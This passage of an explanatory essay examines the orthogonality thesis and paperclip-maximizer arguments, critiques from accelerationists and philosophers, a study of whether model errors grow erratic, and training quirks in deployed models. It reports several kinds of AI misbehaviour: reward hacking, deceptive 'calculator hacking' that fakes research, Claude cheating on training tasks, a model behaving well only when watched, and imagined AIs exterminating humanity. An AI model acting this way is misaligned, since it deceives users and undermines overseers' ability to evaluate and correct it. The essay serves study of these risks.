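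The charge might also succeed as a forecast, which needs no claim about what every possible mind must do. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to everything else may depend on each other, and cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. If he is right, machines might normally become decent as they became capable, and removing the decency might damage the rest of their intelligence.

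The LessWrong essay *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers* goes further, arguing that a machine unable to question its goal would also lack imagination, critical thinking and a sense of the big picture. It concludes that an army of such machines would generally lose to an army of truly intelligent ones. A commenter objected that the best machine for winning a war presumably doesn't need to question whether to win it.

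Dung says that to refute the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to show that a mind can't have, or can't learn, certain problem-solving abilities unless it has certain final goals. He regards it as an open question whether developers could train a machine to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks by rewarding it for just about anything. If rewarding only a few kinds of goal would work, those goals might not include making paperclips, but they might not include kindness either.

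## The claim that paperclips are too boring or too unnatural a goal

Some people reject the paperclip story because they think a superintelligence would have better things to do, not because they expect it to be kind. One is a writer who goes by Lumpenspace, an accelerationist (someone who wants AI to advance faster). In May 2026, in *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, Liron Shapira asked him why a powerful AI wouldn't cover the universe in tiny paperclips. He replied that anything intelligent enough to do so would choose not to, because "It's boring."

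Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the danger of extinction from AI, asked him to imagine a program that can plan a way to do anything. If Shapira told it to pursue paperclips and it did so for twenty years, he asked, why would it then say it was getting bored, when nobody had programmed boredom into it?

Lumpenspace said that no paperclip maximizer will ever exist. He argued that goals become more varied and easier to change as you go from a thermostat to an ant, a mouse, a cat and a person. A paperclip maximizer would break this pattern, with "godlike" means and "insect-like" ends. He couldn't imagine a genius like the mathematician John von Neumann wanting above all to be the best in the world at sudoku. Shapira pointed to the chef in the documentary *Jiro Dreams of Sushi*, who seems highly intelligent and just wants to make perfect sushi. Shapira granted that clever people tend to choose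 more demanding goals, but thought this tendency too weak to rely on for our safety.

### Boring to whom?

What bores us depends on what we care about. A grandmother can look at photographs of her grandson for hours, while a stranger soon tires of them. Paperclips bore Lumpenspace because he doesn't care about them. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a website that explains ideas about AI, answers the question of how the machine would have any fun by saying that we like having fun, but there may be possible minds that don't pursue it.

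Boredom probably exists because it gets us to stop doing things that no longer help. A paperclip maximizer could have a similar mechanism. If it had made a thousand small changes to a furnace without getting any more steel, it should lose interest in the furnace and try something else, but it would have no reason to lose interest in paperclips. Arbital treats curiosity the same way. A machine doesn't need to love science to do it well, as long as it understands at least as well as we do why research now would lead to more paperclips later.

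A goal can also be fascinating and deadly, as it would be for the machine mathematician that wanted your atoms for its brain. Whether a goal is dull and whether it is dangerous are separate questions:

| Goal | Would it bore Lumpenspace? | Would it leave room for people? |
|---|---|---|
| Make as many paperclips as possible | Yes | No |
| Prove as many theorems as possible | Probably not | No |
| Become as intelligent as possible | No | Probably not |
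| Descale one kettle and then stop | Yes | Yes |

Lumpenspace more or less accepts this. He thinks there is almost no chance that AI will leave a universe with nothing of value in it, but about a 30% chance that it will leave one with no biological humans, perhaps within two generations. He prefers to say that it would "supersede" us, and he doesn't mind. An *Australopithecus*, he says, would have found a modern city terrifying, and he is glad that our ancestors had no chance to make us share their values. He is therefore objecting to the story's account of what would come after us, and his objection offers little reassurance to anyone who fears that a superintelligence will kill them.

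### Means that turn into ends

Lumpenspace made his case more carefully in an April 2026 essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. He concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, and that a machine could understand human morality perfectly without adopting it. But he denies that a machine that reflected on itself, kept improving itself and faced competition would keep such a thin goal.

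He takes much of this from the philosopher Nick Land. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes Land's claim that "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." In other words, everything we want for its own sake began as a means to something else and then grew out of proportion. For example, eating sweet things helped our ancestors survive, and now we eat cake for pleasure. Land concludes that the only real purposes are self-preservation, resources, efficiency and creativity, which Omohundro described as means to almost any goal. Lumpenspace adds that intelligence is the highest of them because it improves all the others.

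Pollack finds Land's claim about nature plausible, but it doesn't persuade him to want what Land wants. He reasons that if nature has no higher purpose, he may choose any goal he likes, and he would choose human ones.

Land's claim also fits the paperclip story, though he might not want it to. Evolution has turned many means into ends, but these are mostly things like sugar, sex and gossip, and a love of pure intelligence is fairly rare. If the same thing happened to a machine, it could end up wanting whatever had been useful in its training, like the office AI that wanted full shelves.

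Lumpenspace argues that a paperclip maximizer would lose to its rivals because, as its understanding of physics changed, it would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip, which is a rather vague human idea about bent wire. A machine that wanted only to become more intelligent wouldn't have this extra work. Arbital distinguishes a weak form of the orthogonality thesis, that a paperclip maximizer is possible, from a strong form, that wanting paperclips creates no difficulty beyond the difficulty of making them. If keeping the goal unavoidably required extra work, that would count against the strong form.

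How much this would matter depends on the size of the cost. Take two machines that would each grow by 10% a month if they spent everything on growth. One wants only intelligence. The other wants paperclips and starts out twice as big, but loses a hundredth of its growth to keeping its idea of a paperclip up to date, so it grows by 9.9% a month. The machine that wants intelligence catches up after n months, where

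1.1ⁿ = 2 × 1.099ⁿ

This gives an n of about 762 months, or more than 60 years. If the paperclip machine instead lost half its growth, its rival would catch up in about 15 months. Lumpenspace doesn't estimate how much growth the machine would lose, and it might avoid most of the loss by waiting to decide exactly what a paperclip is until it had beaten everyone else.

In the debate, Shapira said a victorious machine might have clever guards and researchers at the edge of its territory, looking out for aliens, and something pointless in the middle. Lumpenspace argues in his essay that even a machine with no rivals would have to think hard to stay in power, because it would need to repair itself, control its descendants and anticipate new threats. That is a good reason for it to stay intelligent, but not for it to stop wanting paperclips. He calls the possibility of a machine with no rivals "the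 real crux" and admits that his view would be much less comforting if a machine with a thin goal won early.

Competition also may not favor intelligence. A commenter on the essay pointed out that ants are very successful, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, fast-copying programs might defeat a few very clever ones. Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't trying to rule the world, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

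His argument that thinking changes goals is more promising. He says the urge to explore the next valley eventually led people to map the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Land neatly illustrates how this could happen to a machine by changing a common thought experiment. In the usual version, which Arbital repeats, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the murders. Land instead offers him a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee.

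A paperclip maximizer might well swallow this pill. Suppose that it expects to make 1 trillion paperclips as it is. The pill would let it make 10 trillion, but there is a 50% chance that it would lose interest in paperclips and make none. The expected number, in trillions, is

refuse: 1

swallow: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

So a machine could have good reasons to risk losing its goal, and a machine that improved itself many times might take that risk many times. This is a more realistic way to lose a goal than boredom. But the machine would take the pill without knowing what it would want next, and nothing in the example makes its new goal more interesting than the old one or better for us.

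### Deutsch's creative machines

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, also thinks that a general intelligence must be able to change its aims. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". He explained why to Steven Pinker in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*.

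Deutsch says that if you had asked someone in 1900 how to produce as much electricity as we might want in 2000, they would never have suggested studying the uranium atom. A machine whose designers had kept it from thinking about uranium couldn't have invented nuclear power. Since nobody knows in advance which ideas will matter, a creative machine can't have limits on what it thinks about, and Deutsch concludes that it can't be obedient either.

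Pinker, here defending the separation of goals from intelligence, asked why a machine with no limits on its knowledge would also need to have no limits on its goals. Deutsch answered that the machine would have to choose between steam engines, batteries and solar power. He argued that it would need values to make that choice, and that it would eventually reach a dead end unless it could change them.

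But these are different ways of producing electricity. The machine could switch from steam to uranium without wanting anything except more electricity, just as a paperclip maximizer could switch from steel to plastic. Deutsch may be right that people can't be creative without also questioning their deepest aims, but his example doesn't show that this is true of every creative mind.

Even if an intelligent machine must be able to criticize any goal, that includes good goals. Deutsch doesn't promise that such machines would be safe. He thinks they would be people with rights, that forcing them to work for us would be slavery, and that the likeliest AI disaster is a slave revolt. He would rather raise them as members of society. He says we do this very well with children, of whom at most about one in 100 million becomes a serious danger. But all of those children had human brains, so we can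 infer little from them about how well the same upbringing would work on a mind without one.

### Values that evolved with intelligence

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume that intelligence and values are separate. He argues that the two evolved together in living things.

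An organism dies if it stops rebuilding itself. Evolution has given it a dislike of bitter tastes, which makes it spit out poisonous berries before they can harm it. Heylighen calls mechanisms like this "vicarious selectors", because they stand in for natural selection by rejecting bad choices before those choices kill the animal. Evolution has added thousands of them, including pain, fear, curiosity and social norms. They often conflict, and no part of the animal adds them up into a single score. Many also combine knowledge with values. A foul smell, for example, is both unpleasant and a prediction that the food will make you ill.

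Heylighen thinks that any intelligence needs something like this because of the "frame problem", the impossibility of examining everything that might turn out to be relevant. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves a turn and 60 turns, there are

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

possible sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world is much worse. A paperclip maximizer that set out to eliminate every obstacle would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, and then the ways in which its solutions might interfere with each other. Animals cope because their values tell them what to ignore.

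Heylighen argues that language models have absorbed our values along with our knowledge. They learned to predict human writing, and people then rewarded them for satisfactory answers. At each step they consider only plausible continuations, and most of what people publish condemns murder. Heylighen therefore says that a very intelligent model asked to design a system for maximizing paperclip production might invent new materials, but the probability that it would suggest using human flesh is zero.

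He concludes that we can dismiss the fear that today's models will try to overpower us, because they have no drive to survive and their goals come from their users. He still worries that models will help bad people, or harm someone while trying to help. He also warns against letting AI agents copy themselves, because natural selection could then give them interests of their own.

Heylighen is right that a machine needs some way of deciding what is relevant, but it can use its own goal to do that. Chess programs beat every human without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences because they concentrate on moves that look likely to help them win, and winning is their only goal. A paperclip maximizer could likewise learn to notice iron ore and ignore the nesting birds. It could act without first eliminating every possible obstacle, just as a mining company can start digging without finding every bird's nest.

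He also rejects the separation of intelligence from goals, but his account of language models seems to imply something like it. If their goals come from their users, the same model can work for a nurse or a swindler with equal skill. He could answer that the model's learned values would stop it from helping the swindler, but he accepts that people sometimes get around these safeguards.

Heylighen's prediction about human flesh is reasonable for a chatbot drafting a business plan, but it is harder to extend to a machine that developers have repeatedly rewarded for results. He himself says that forcing a model to maximize one measure would be a bad idea and would encourage it to exploit loopholes, but a company could still do it.

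### How far training resembles evolution

Yudkowsky uses evolution to argue that training could produce a machine with strange goals, while Lumpenspace and Heylighen use it to argue that a paperclip maximizer is unlikely. They can't all be right about what evolution shows, and it may be a poor guide to training anyway.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes a large difference between evolution and the training of neural networks. The animals in a generation learn throughout their lives, together taking many billions of learning steps, but what they learned is lost when they die. Evolution only slightly changes the mix of traits in the next generation. Training adjusts the network itself and keeps the result, so it resembles an animal's learning during its life more than the evolution of its species.

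Pope argued that the sudden rise of human abilities is little evidence of how AI's abilities will grow, but the difference matters for values too. A language model has no ancestors who starved, so we shouldn't expect it to fear hunger, which supports Heylighen. But Heylighen trusts animals' values because evolution has removed those that systematically led them astray. An animal that regularly enjoyed poison, for example, would leave few descendants. Training will remove a model's odd preference only if the preference lowers its score, and developers have had only years to find the mistakes, compared with the billions of years evolution has had.

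Lumpenspace's progression from ant to mouse to cat to person has a related weakness. All four evolved and had to find food, avoid predators and reproduce, so it isn't surprising that the cleverer ones developed more varied interests. A machine that never had to do any of this might not follow the pattern.

### Possible minds and likely ones

Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, points out that a species devoted to its own extinction is possible, but we shouldn't expect one to evolve. Similarly, developers train language models to predict text, not to fill the world with some object, so we shouldn't directly expect a paperclip maximizer. Marks still thinks training could produce goals that threaten us, but that claim needs a further argument about what training does.

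The orthogonality thesis doesn't show that an intelligent mind is likely to want paperclips. Arbital presents it as a claim about the whole range of possible minds, and says it implies nothing about which ones researchers will want to build. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible descriptions, and a single exception is enough to refute a claim about all of them. This makes it risky to insist that no intelligent mind could want paperclips.

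Heylighen's own figures show why. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are

10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰

possible answers of 500 words. Almost all of them are gibberish, yet language models seldom write gibberish, because training steers them toward the tiny share that makes sense. Training might steer them away from worthless goals just as effectively. It might also do much worse with goals, since anyone can recognize gibberish on the page, while a bad goal may not show until the machine has a chance to act on it.

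*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses people who fear AI of switching between two claims. When challenged, they say only that intelligence and bad goals can go together. The rest of the time, they talk as if we should expect almost no relationship between the two, which makes a hostile AI seem more likely than they have shown. The complaint is fair where people do this, and Lumpenspace and Heylighen are right to ask for evidence about the machines we are likely to build.

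The modest claim that a paperclip maximizer is possible still matters. If it is true, we can't count on a machine to correct our mistakes merely because it is intelligent. A main reason Arbital gives for discussing the thesis is that people might make a mistake while trying to build a kind AI, and the AI would not automatically decide to be kind anyway.

Lumpenspace says it would count against his forecast if more capable models kept their literal training targets even as their understanding of the world changed completely, or if agents seeking intelligence regularly lost to agents with narrow, rigid goals. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with either result, so only experiments can settle whether his forecast is right.

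## A 2026 study of whether capable models fail consistently or erratically

A paperclip maximizer is dangerous partly because everything it does serves the same goal, every time it is run. Some critics say no real mind works like this, since even the cleverest people contradict themselves and sabotage their own plans. If AI models become more erratic as they become more capable, the paperclip maximizer is a poor guide to how they will go wrong, even if such a machine is possible.

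### Partly goal-directed machines

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argues that people who fear AI use the term "goal-directed" too loosely. A perfect maximizer always takes the action that scores best, so it has a reason to control anything that could affect its score. But finding the best action every time would take more computation than any physical machine could manage. Real agents, including people, only push toward their goals some of the time, and Grace calls them "pseudo-agents".

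She imagines a range of machines that begins with an ordinary thermostat. A better thermostat might also open and close the windows. A machine much further along the range upgrades your house, buys research and builds a vast mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. Many useful machines could stay close to the simple end. A housekeeping robot might run on a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could tidy the house every day without looking for new ways to tidy, and none of its reflexes would lead it to think about improving itself.

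Grace suspects that customers would often prefer machines like this. If maximizers tend to cause disasters, they should also cause smaller problems for their owners. Employers already tend to prefer people who follow rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. An AI that ran Walmart could plan and forecast like a good executive without building nanotechnology to manipulate people's brains.

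A common reply is that inconsistent agents have a reason to become more consistent. Say a machine prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. A trader could keep swapping its fruit around this circle, charging a little for each improvement, so the machine would benefit from fixing its preferences. Grace points out that it might not succeed. If it lowers the value it places on oranges to match pears, it will now prefer bananas to oranges, and its preferences will still be circular.

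Grace's argument is weaker for the jobs that companies most want AI to do. A robot made of reflexes can tidy a house, but it would struggle to discover a drug, because nobody knows in advance which reflexes it would need. She also concedes that humans, who may be far from perfect maximizers, are already similar enough to them to be alarming.

### A survey of hot messes

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher now at Anthropic, tried to test this assumption, which he credits Grace with examining. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) begins with the version of the paperclip story in which a machine is given a careless order, and objects that it requires a "supercoherent" machine, one that behaves much more consistently than any person or institution. He proposed instead what he calls the hot mess theory, which holds that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be.

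He persuaded 14 scientists he knew to help. Four of them drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entries in all. Five people then ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well their behavior fit a single, consistent set of goals. None of them knew his hypothesis, and nobody ranked both qualities.

One group rated intelligence and another rated coherence, and the entries rated more intelligent tended to be rated less coherent. This was true of living creatures, organizations and AI models. The raters also judged the AI models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. But while the raters largely agreed about intelligence, they disagreed widely about coherence, so they may not all have meant the same thing by it.

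Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot experiment and suggested that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, and only seem less so because we understand fewer of the things they do. A LessWrong reader made a similar point about an oak tree in a discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. If you put the tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water, it won't pull the lever when it is thirsty. An oak seems coherent because its behavior is easy to describe, which has little to do with how well it pursues a goal.

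The pseudonymous writer Gwern made the more basic objection that being consistent is no protection against something vastly more powerful. A person may be much less coherent than an amoeba, but the amoeba still dies when the person pours bleach down the drain.

Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated this. He suggested that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share that it applies coherently. With invented numbers, a modest but consistent agent might have

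100 × 0.8 = 80

and a brilliant but messy one

1,000 × 0.3 = 300

The messy agent wastes most of its ability and is still almost four times as effective.

If the hot mess theory is right, powerful AI could still be dangerous, but in a different way. Sohl-Dickstein expects the harm from erratic machines to be more like industrial accidents, and he thinks we would see the problem at every stage of development. By contrast, a supercoherent machine with a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until the difference between its goal and the intended one mattered.

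### Splitting the error in two

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to replace the raters' opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a research fellowship at Anthropic, gave AI models the same questions many times and examined whether they went wrong in the same way each time. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

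Bias is the distance between the average attempt and the right answer. Variance measures how widely the attempts scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from the scatter:

error-incoherence = variance / error

It runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Two hypothetical machines fill bags that should each hold 1 kg of paperclips. One consistently overfills them, with bags that average 1.3 kg and vary little. The other is more erratic, and its bags average 1.1 kg.

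| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn machine | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Erratic machine | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.75 |

The erratic machine has much the higher error-incoherence, but it is also better at filling bags.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The models answered multiple-choice questions on advanced science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), as well as safety questions, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. They also tried to fix real software bugs in SWE-bench, which checks repairs with automatic tests. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For the multiple-choice questions, they split the error using a version of the formula suited to probabilities,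 and other versions gave similar results.

They also trained small networks to imitate a simple mathematical procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. This gave them a small goal-seeking system whose goal they knew exactly.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Across these tasks, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from inconsistency. In one example, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options for a question about being disconnected on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

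Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty might explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for why length and inconsistency go together. A short argument might plausibly support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could support any of them. The effect would then come from the questions, whichever model was answering, and the experiment would show nothing about the models themselves.

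A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it much more. If you poured ten of the erratic machine's bags together and divided the paperclips equally, the variance would fall from 0.03 to 0.003 and the error-incoherence from 0.75 to about 0.23. But averaging can't correct an action that is already irreversible, such as an agent deleting a customer's files.

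Model size had a less uniform effect. Hägele and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion adjustable numbers, reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. On the easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, although the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not on MMLU.

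In the bowl experiment, larger networks had less bias and less variance, but the bias fell much faster. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. This would be good news if it carried over to large models, because the paperclip story depends on a machine becoming extremely good at pursuing goals before it has the right one. But RobertM (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the smallest networks missed the target because they lacked skill. They never had a different goal, so their failures are weak evidence about a machine that does.

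RobertM also complained that the researchers had emphasized the cases in which larger models were more erratic. The criticism led Hägele and colleagues to revise their summary, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and the incoherence of errors as inconsistent and calls the result about long tasks their most robust finding. The study therefore gives no sign that models become single-minded simply by growing, but it doesn't confirm that getting smarter makes them more erratic either.

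### Mistakes the measure can't see

Error-incoherence measures only the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and RobertM thinks it is a strange thing to find comforting for that reason. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which hardly ever goes wrong but has an error-incoherence of nearly 1. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would still be a much better position to be in. If such a model did pursue a bad goal, he would expect the goal to vary between copies of the model and over time, unless its developers had directly trained it to pursue that goal.

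Some of the trouble came from the word "incoherent", which people ordinarily use for someone who rambles or can't follow a plan. The study didn't measure that. One of the researchers said on LessWrong that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise. A commenter there added that skilled players often need to be unpredictable. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, the best strategy is to choose at random.

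The coding measure has a related blind spot. It gives each test a 1 if the model's repair passes and a 0 if it fails. A model that passes a test in 27 of 30 attempts has an average of 0.9, so

bias² = 0.1² = 0.01

variance = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

and its error-incoherence on that test is 0.9. Those figures would be the same whether the model had made three careless slips or had deliberately sabotaged the code three times.

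RobertM's most serious complaint is that the study assumes that models don't deceive their testers. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a deceptive model would show up as biased, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. But the test would detect that bias only if the model misbehaved during it. If the model behaved well whenever it thought researchers were watching, like the office AI that wanted full shelves, its only measured errors would be accidental, and it would look erratic and harmless.

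David Johnston, commenting on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, gave the best defense of the measure. Yudkowsky and others fear that AI will become very good at achieving goals before it has the right ones. Such an AI would usually find the best way to pursue its wrong goal and have little reason to vary its approach, so its failures should be consistent. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against this fear. Johnston thought a fair summary would call the evidence "extremely weak" but welcome having any way to study the question.

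The method also needs a known right answer. Researchers can mark a science question or test a piece of code, but they have no answer key for a model's ultimate goals. Hägele and colleagues also believe that the training objectives were about right for the tasks they chose. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error will come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model will pursue the wrong thing more reliably. They therefore think their results make research on reward hacking, in which a model scores well by a route its designers didn't want, relatively more important.

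The researchers suggest that future failures may look like an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. Such failures could have several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* separates an agent that forgets an instruction during a long task, an agent that never checks whether an action is dangerous, and an agent that understands the danger and goes ahead. One could tell them apart by repeating the instruction just before the decision, or by letting the agent ask for more information. If neither helps, the problem probably lies in the agent's values. The critique predicts that forgetting will account for most of the inconsistency in long tasks. If so, better memory might fix much of it.

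The researchers did their work in the summer of 2025. Companies have since replaced the models they tested with far more capable ones, including agents that persistently pursued narrow aims in 2026. Sohl-Dickstein expects measurements like these to predict a superintelligence's errors better than thought experiments do, since trends in small models have often continued in large ones. That expectation is reasonable for the finding about long tasks, but the finding about size is harder to extend because it varied even among the models he helped to test.

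### Amodei on models with many motives

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also doubts that AI models pursue one narrow goal, but he bases this on what he thinks they learn from us. He challenges the paperclip story directly in the warnings of an essay he published on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

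Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, rejects the claim that powerful AI will inevitably seek power and destroy us. He says the claim relies on an unstated assumption that models focus obsessively on a "single, coherent, narrow goal", whereas his company's researchers have found them far more psychologically complex. A model picks up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters, or "personas", from the human writing it is trained on. Amodei says later training is thought to mostly select among these personas rather than give the model a new goal. It can also teach the model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out every method from the intended result. If you asked such a model to run a paperclip factory, it might behave like the conscientious managers described in its training data.

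This supports Ted Chiang's objection about insight, which is stronger against a machine with many values. But a model could also pick up the motives of murderers and tyrants, since people have written about them as well as about conscientious managers. Amodei suggests that an AI might seek power because it had taken on the personality of an evil mastermind, and that it might enjoy the role more than anything it could do with the power.

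He gives an example of how humanlike the problem can be. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat on its training tasks but left it ways to do so. Claude cheated, decided that it must be a "bad person", and began to misbehave in other ways. The researchers solved this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because that would help them understand the tasks. Claude could then cheat and still think of itself as good. This reassurance wouldn't affect a paperclip maximizer, which doesn't care whether it is good.

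Amodei still considers AI an existential danger. He argues that models develop many strange behaviors for many reasons, and that some of these will be focused and persistent and some will be destructive. He also says that more capable models stay coherent for longer, because they need to in order to finish longer tasks. His claim and his own company's study can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Suppose an old model completes 20 long tasks out of 100 and usually fails the others in the same way, while a new one completes 90 and fails the other ten in ten different ways. The new model's errors are more erratic, but it is much better at finishing tasks. If it ever acquired a destructive aim, it might also be better at carrying it out.

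An AI could arrive at some of the aims Amodei imagines by thinking too much. It might decide that it is in a video game that it can win only by eliminating all the other players. Or it might step back, as Chiang says a superintelligence should, and reflect on morality. It might then notice how many animals humans eat and how many species they have driven to extinction, and conclude that it should exterminate humanity.

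## Deployed models that acquired pointless habits in training

Over several months in 2025 and 2026, OpenAI's models talked more and more about goblins. The paperclip story depends on an explanation of how a machine could end up wanting something its developers never chose, and the goblins are a well-documented case of training producing at least a habit that nobody chose.

### A reward for being nerdy

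According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff first saw the pattern after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody was especially alarmed.

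The creatures multiplied again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one came with instructions to be playful, to love science and to undercut pretension. It produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblins. Dividing each group's share of the goblins by its share of the responses gives

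Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7

everything else: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.34

so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as the average response without that personality.

The instructions explain some of this, since a playful writer might well mention a goblin, but training explains more. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI had designed one of these scores to encourage the Nerdy personality. When staff compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words, this score tended to be higher for the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. That figure is a share of datasets, not of answers, and it doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. But even a small difference can have a large effect when training applies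 it repeatedly.

OpenAI wanted a playful style and had no view on goblins. Its measure of playfulness happened to give extra credit for them.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in responses written without those instructions, and during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them.

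This is less mysterious than it sounds. A network uses the same internal numbers for every conversation, and the Nerdy instructions are just more text for it to process. Training could therefore get more goblins into Nerdy answers in two ways. It could strengthen the connection between the instructions and goblins, or it could make goblins more likely in general. Here are some invented figures for each case:

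| Goblins per 10,000 responses | With Nerdy instructions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 1 |
| Training strengthens the connection | 100 | 1 |
| Training makes goblins likelier everywhere | 100 | 2 |

Both changes earn the same reward, because the Nerdy score never applies to the answers in the last column. Unless something else in training penalizes goblins in those answers, nothing reduces their number. OpenAI's measurements look more like the bottom row. The company says only that the evidence suggests the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. Training a second model without that reward would be a firmer test of whether it did.

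The habit could also pass from one model to the next. Besides rewarding a model's own attempts, developers train it to imitate example answers, some of them written by models. This method is called supervised fine-tuning. If the Nerdy reward makes a model mention goblins more often, and developers reuse some of its answers as examples, the next round of training directly trains a model to mention them. The examples may not include the Nerdy instructions, so a model can learn to mention goblins even when it isn't told to be Nerdy.

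GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never launched with a Nerdy personality. OpenAI found many mentions of both creatures in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Training didn't weed out this odd preference, because the preference raised the model's score.

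### One plus one

GPT-5.1 also silently called up a calculator and added 1 and 1 on about 5% of unrelated queries, Scott Alexander writes in a footnote to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. He supposes that training had somehow reinforced using the calculator. He sees this as an example of an AI that "wants" to repeat the sorts of actions that helped it succeed in the past.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) defines what OpenAI calls "calculator hacking" as using the web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Adding 1 and 1 was useless to the user, but it may have made the model look as though it had done some research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the habit among deceptive behaviors as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". Perhaps training rewarded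 the model for using the browser, and this sum was the easiest way to use it. This is a guess, but it fits OpenAI's description of the habit as a form of reward hacking.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behavior in its study of the GPT-5 series. Later models did it far less: Williams and colleagues found it in 11.0 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 from GPT-5.4. If Alexander's 5% is right, the rate for GPT-5.1 was around 5,000 per 100,000, so the habit almost disappeared in GPT-5.2 and then more than tripled by GPT-5.4.

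Alexander also passes on a social media report about the newer GPT-5.6. While looking for papers on graph theory, the model searched for Netflix, the restaurant chain Steak n Shake and a trip to Universal Studios, and looked up the word "they" in a dictionary five times. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that pointless tool use didn't end with GPT-5.1.

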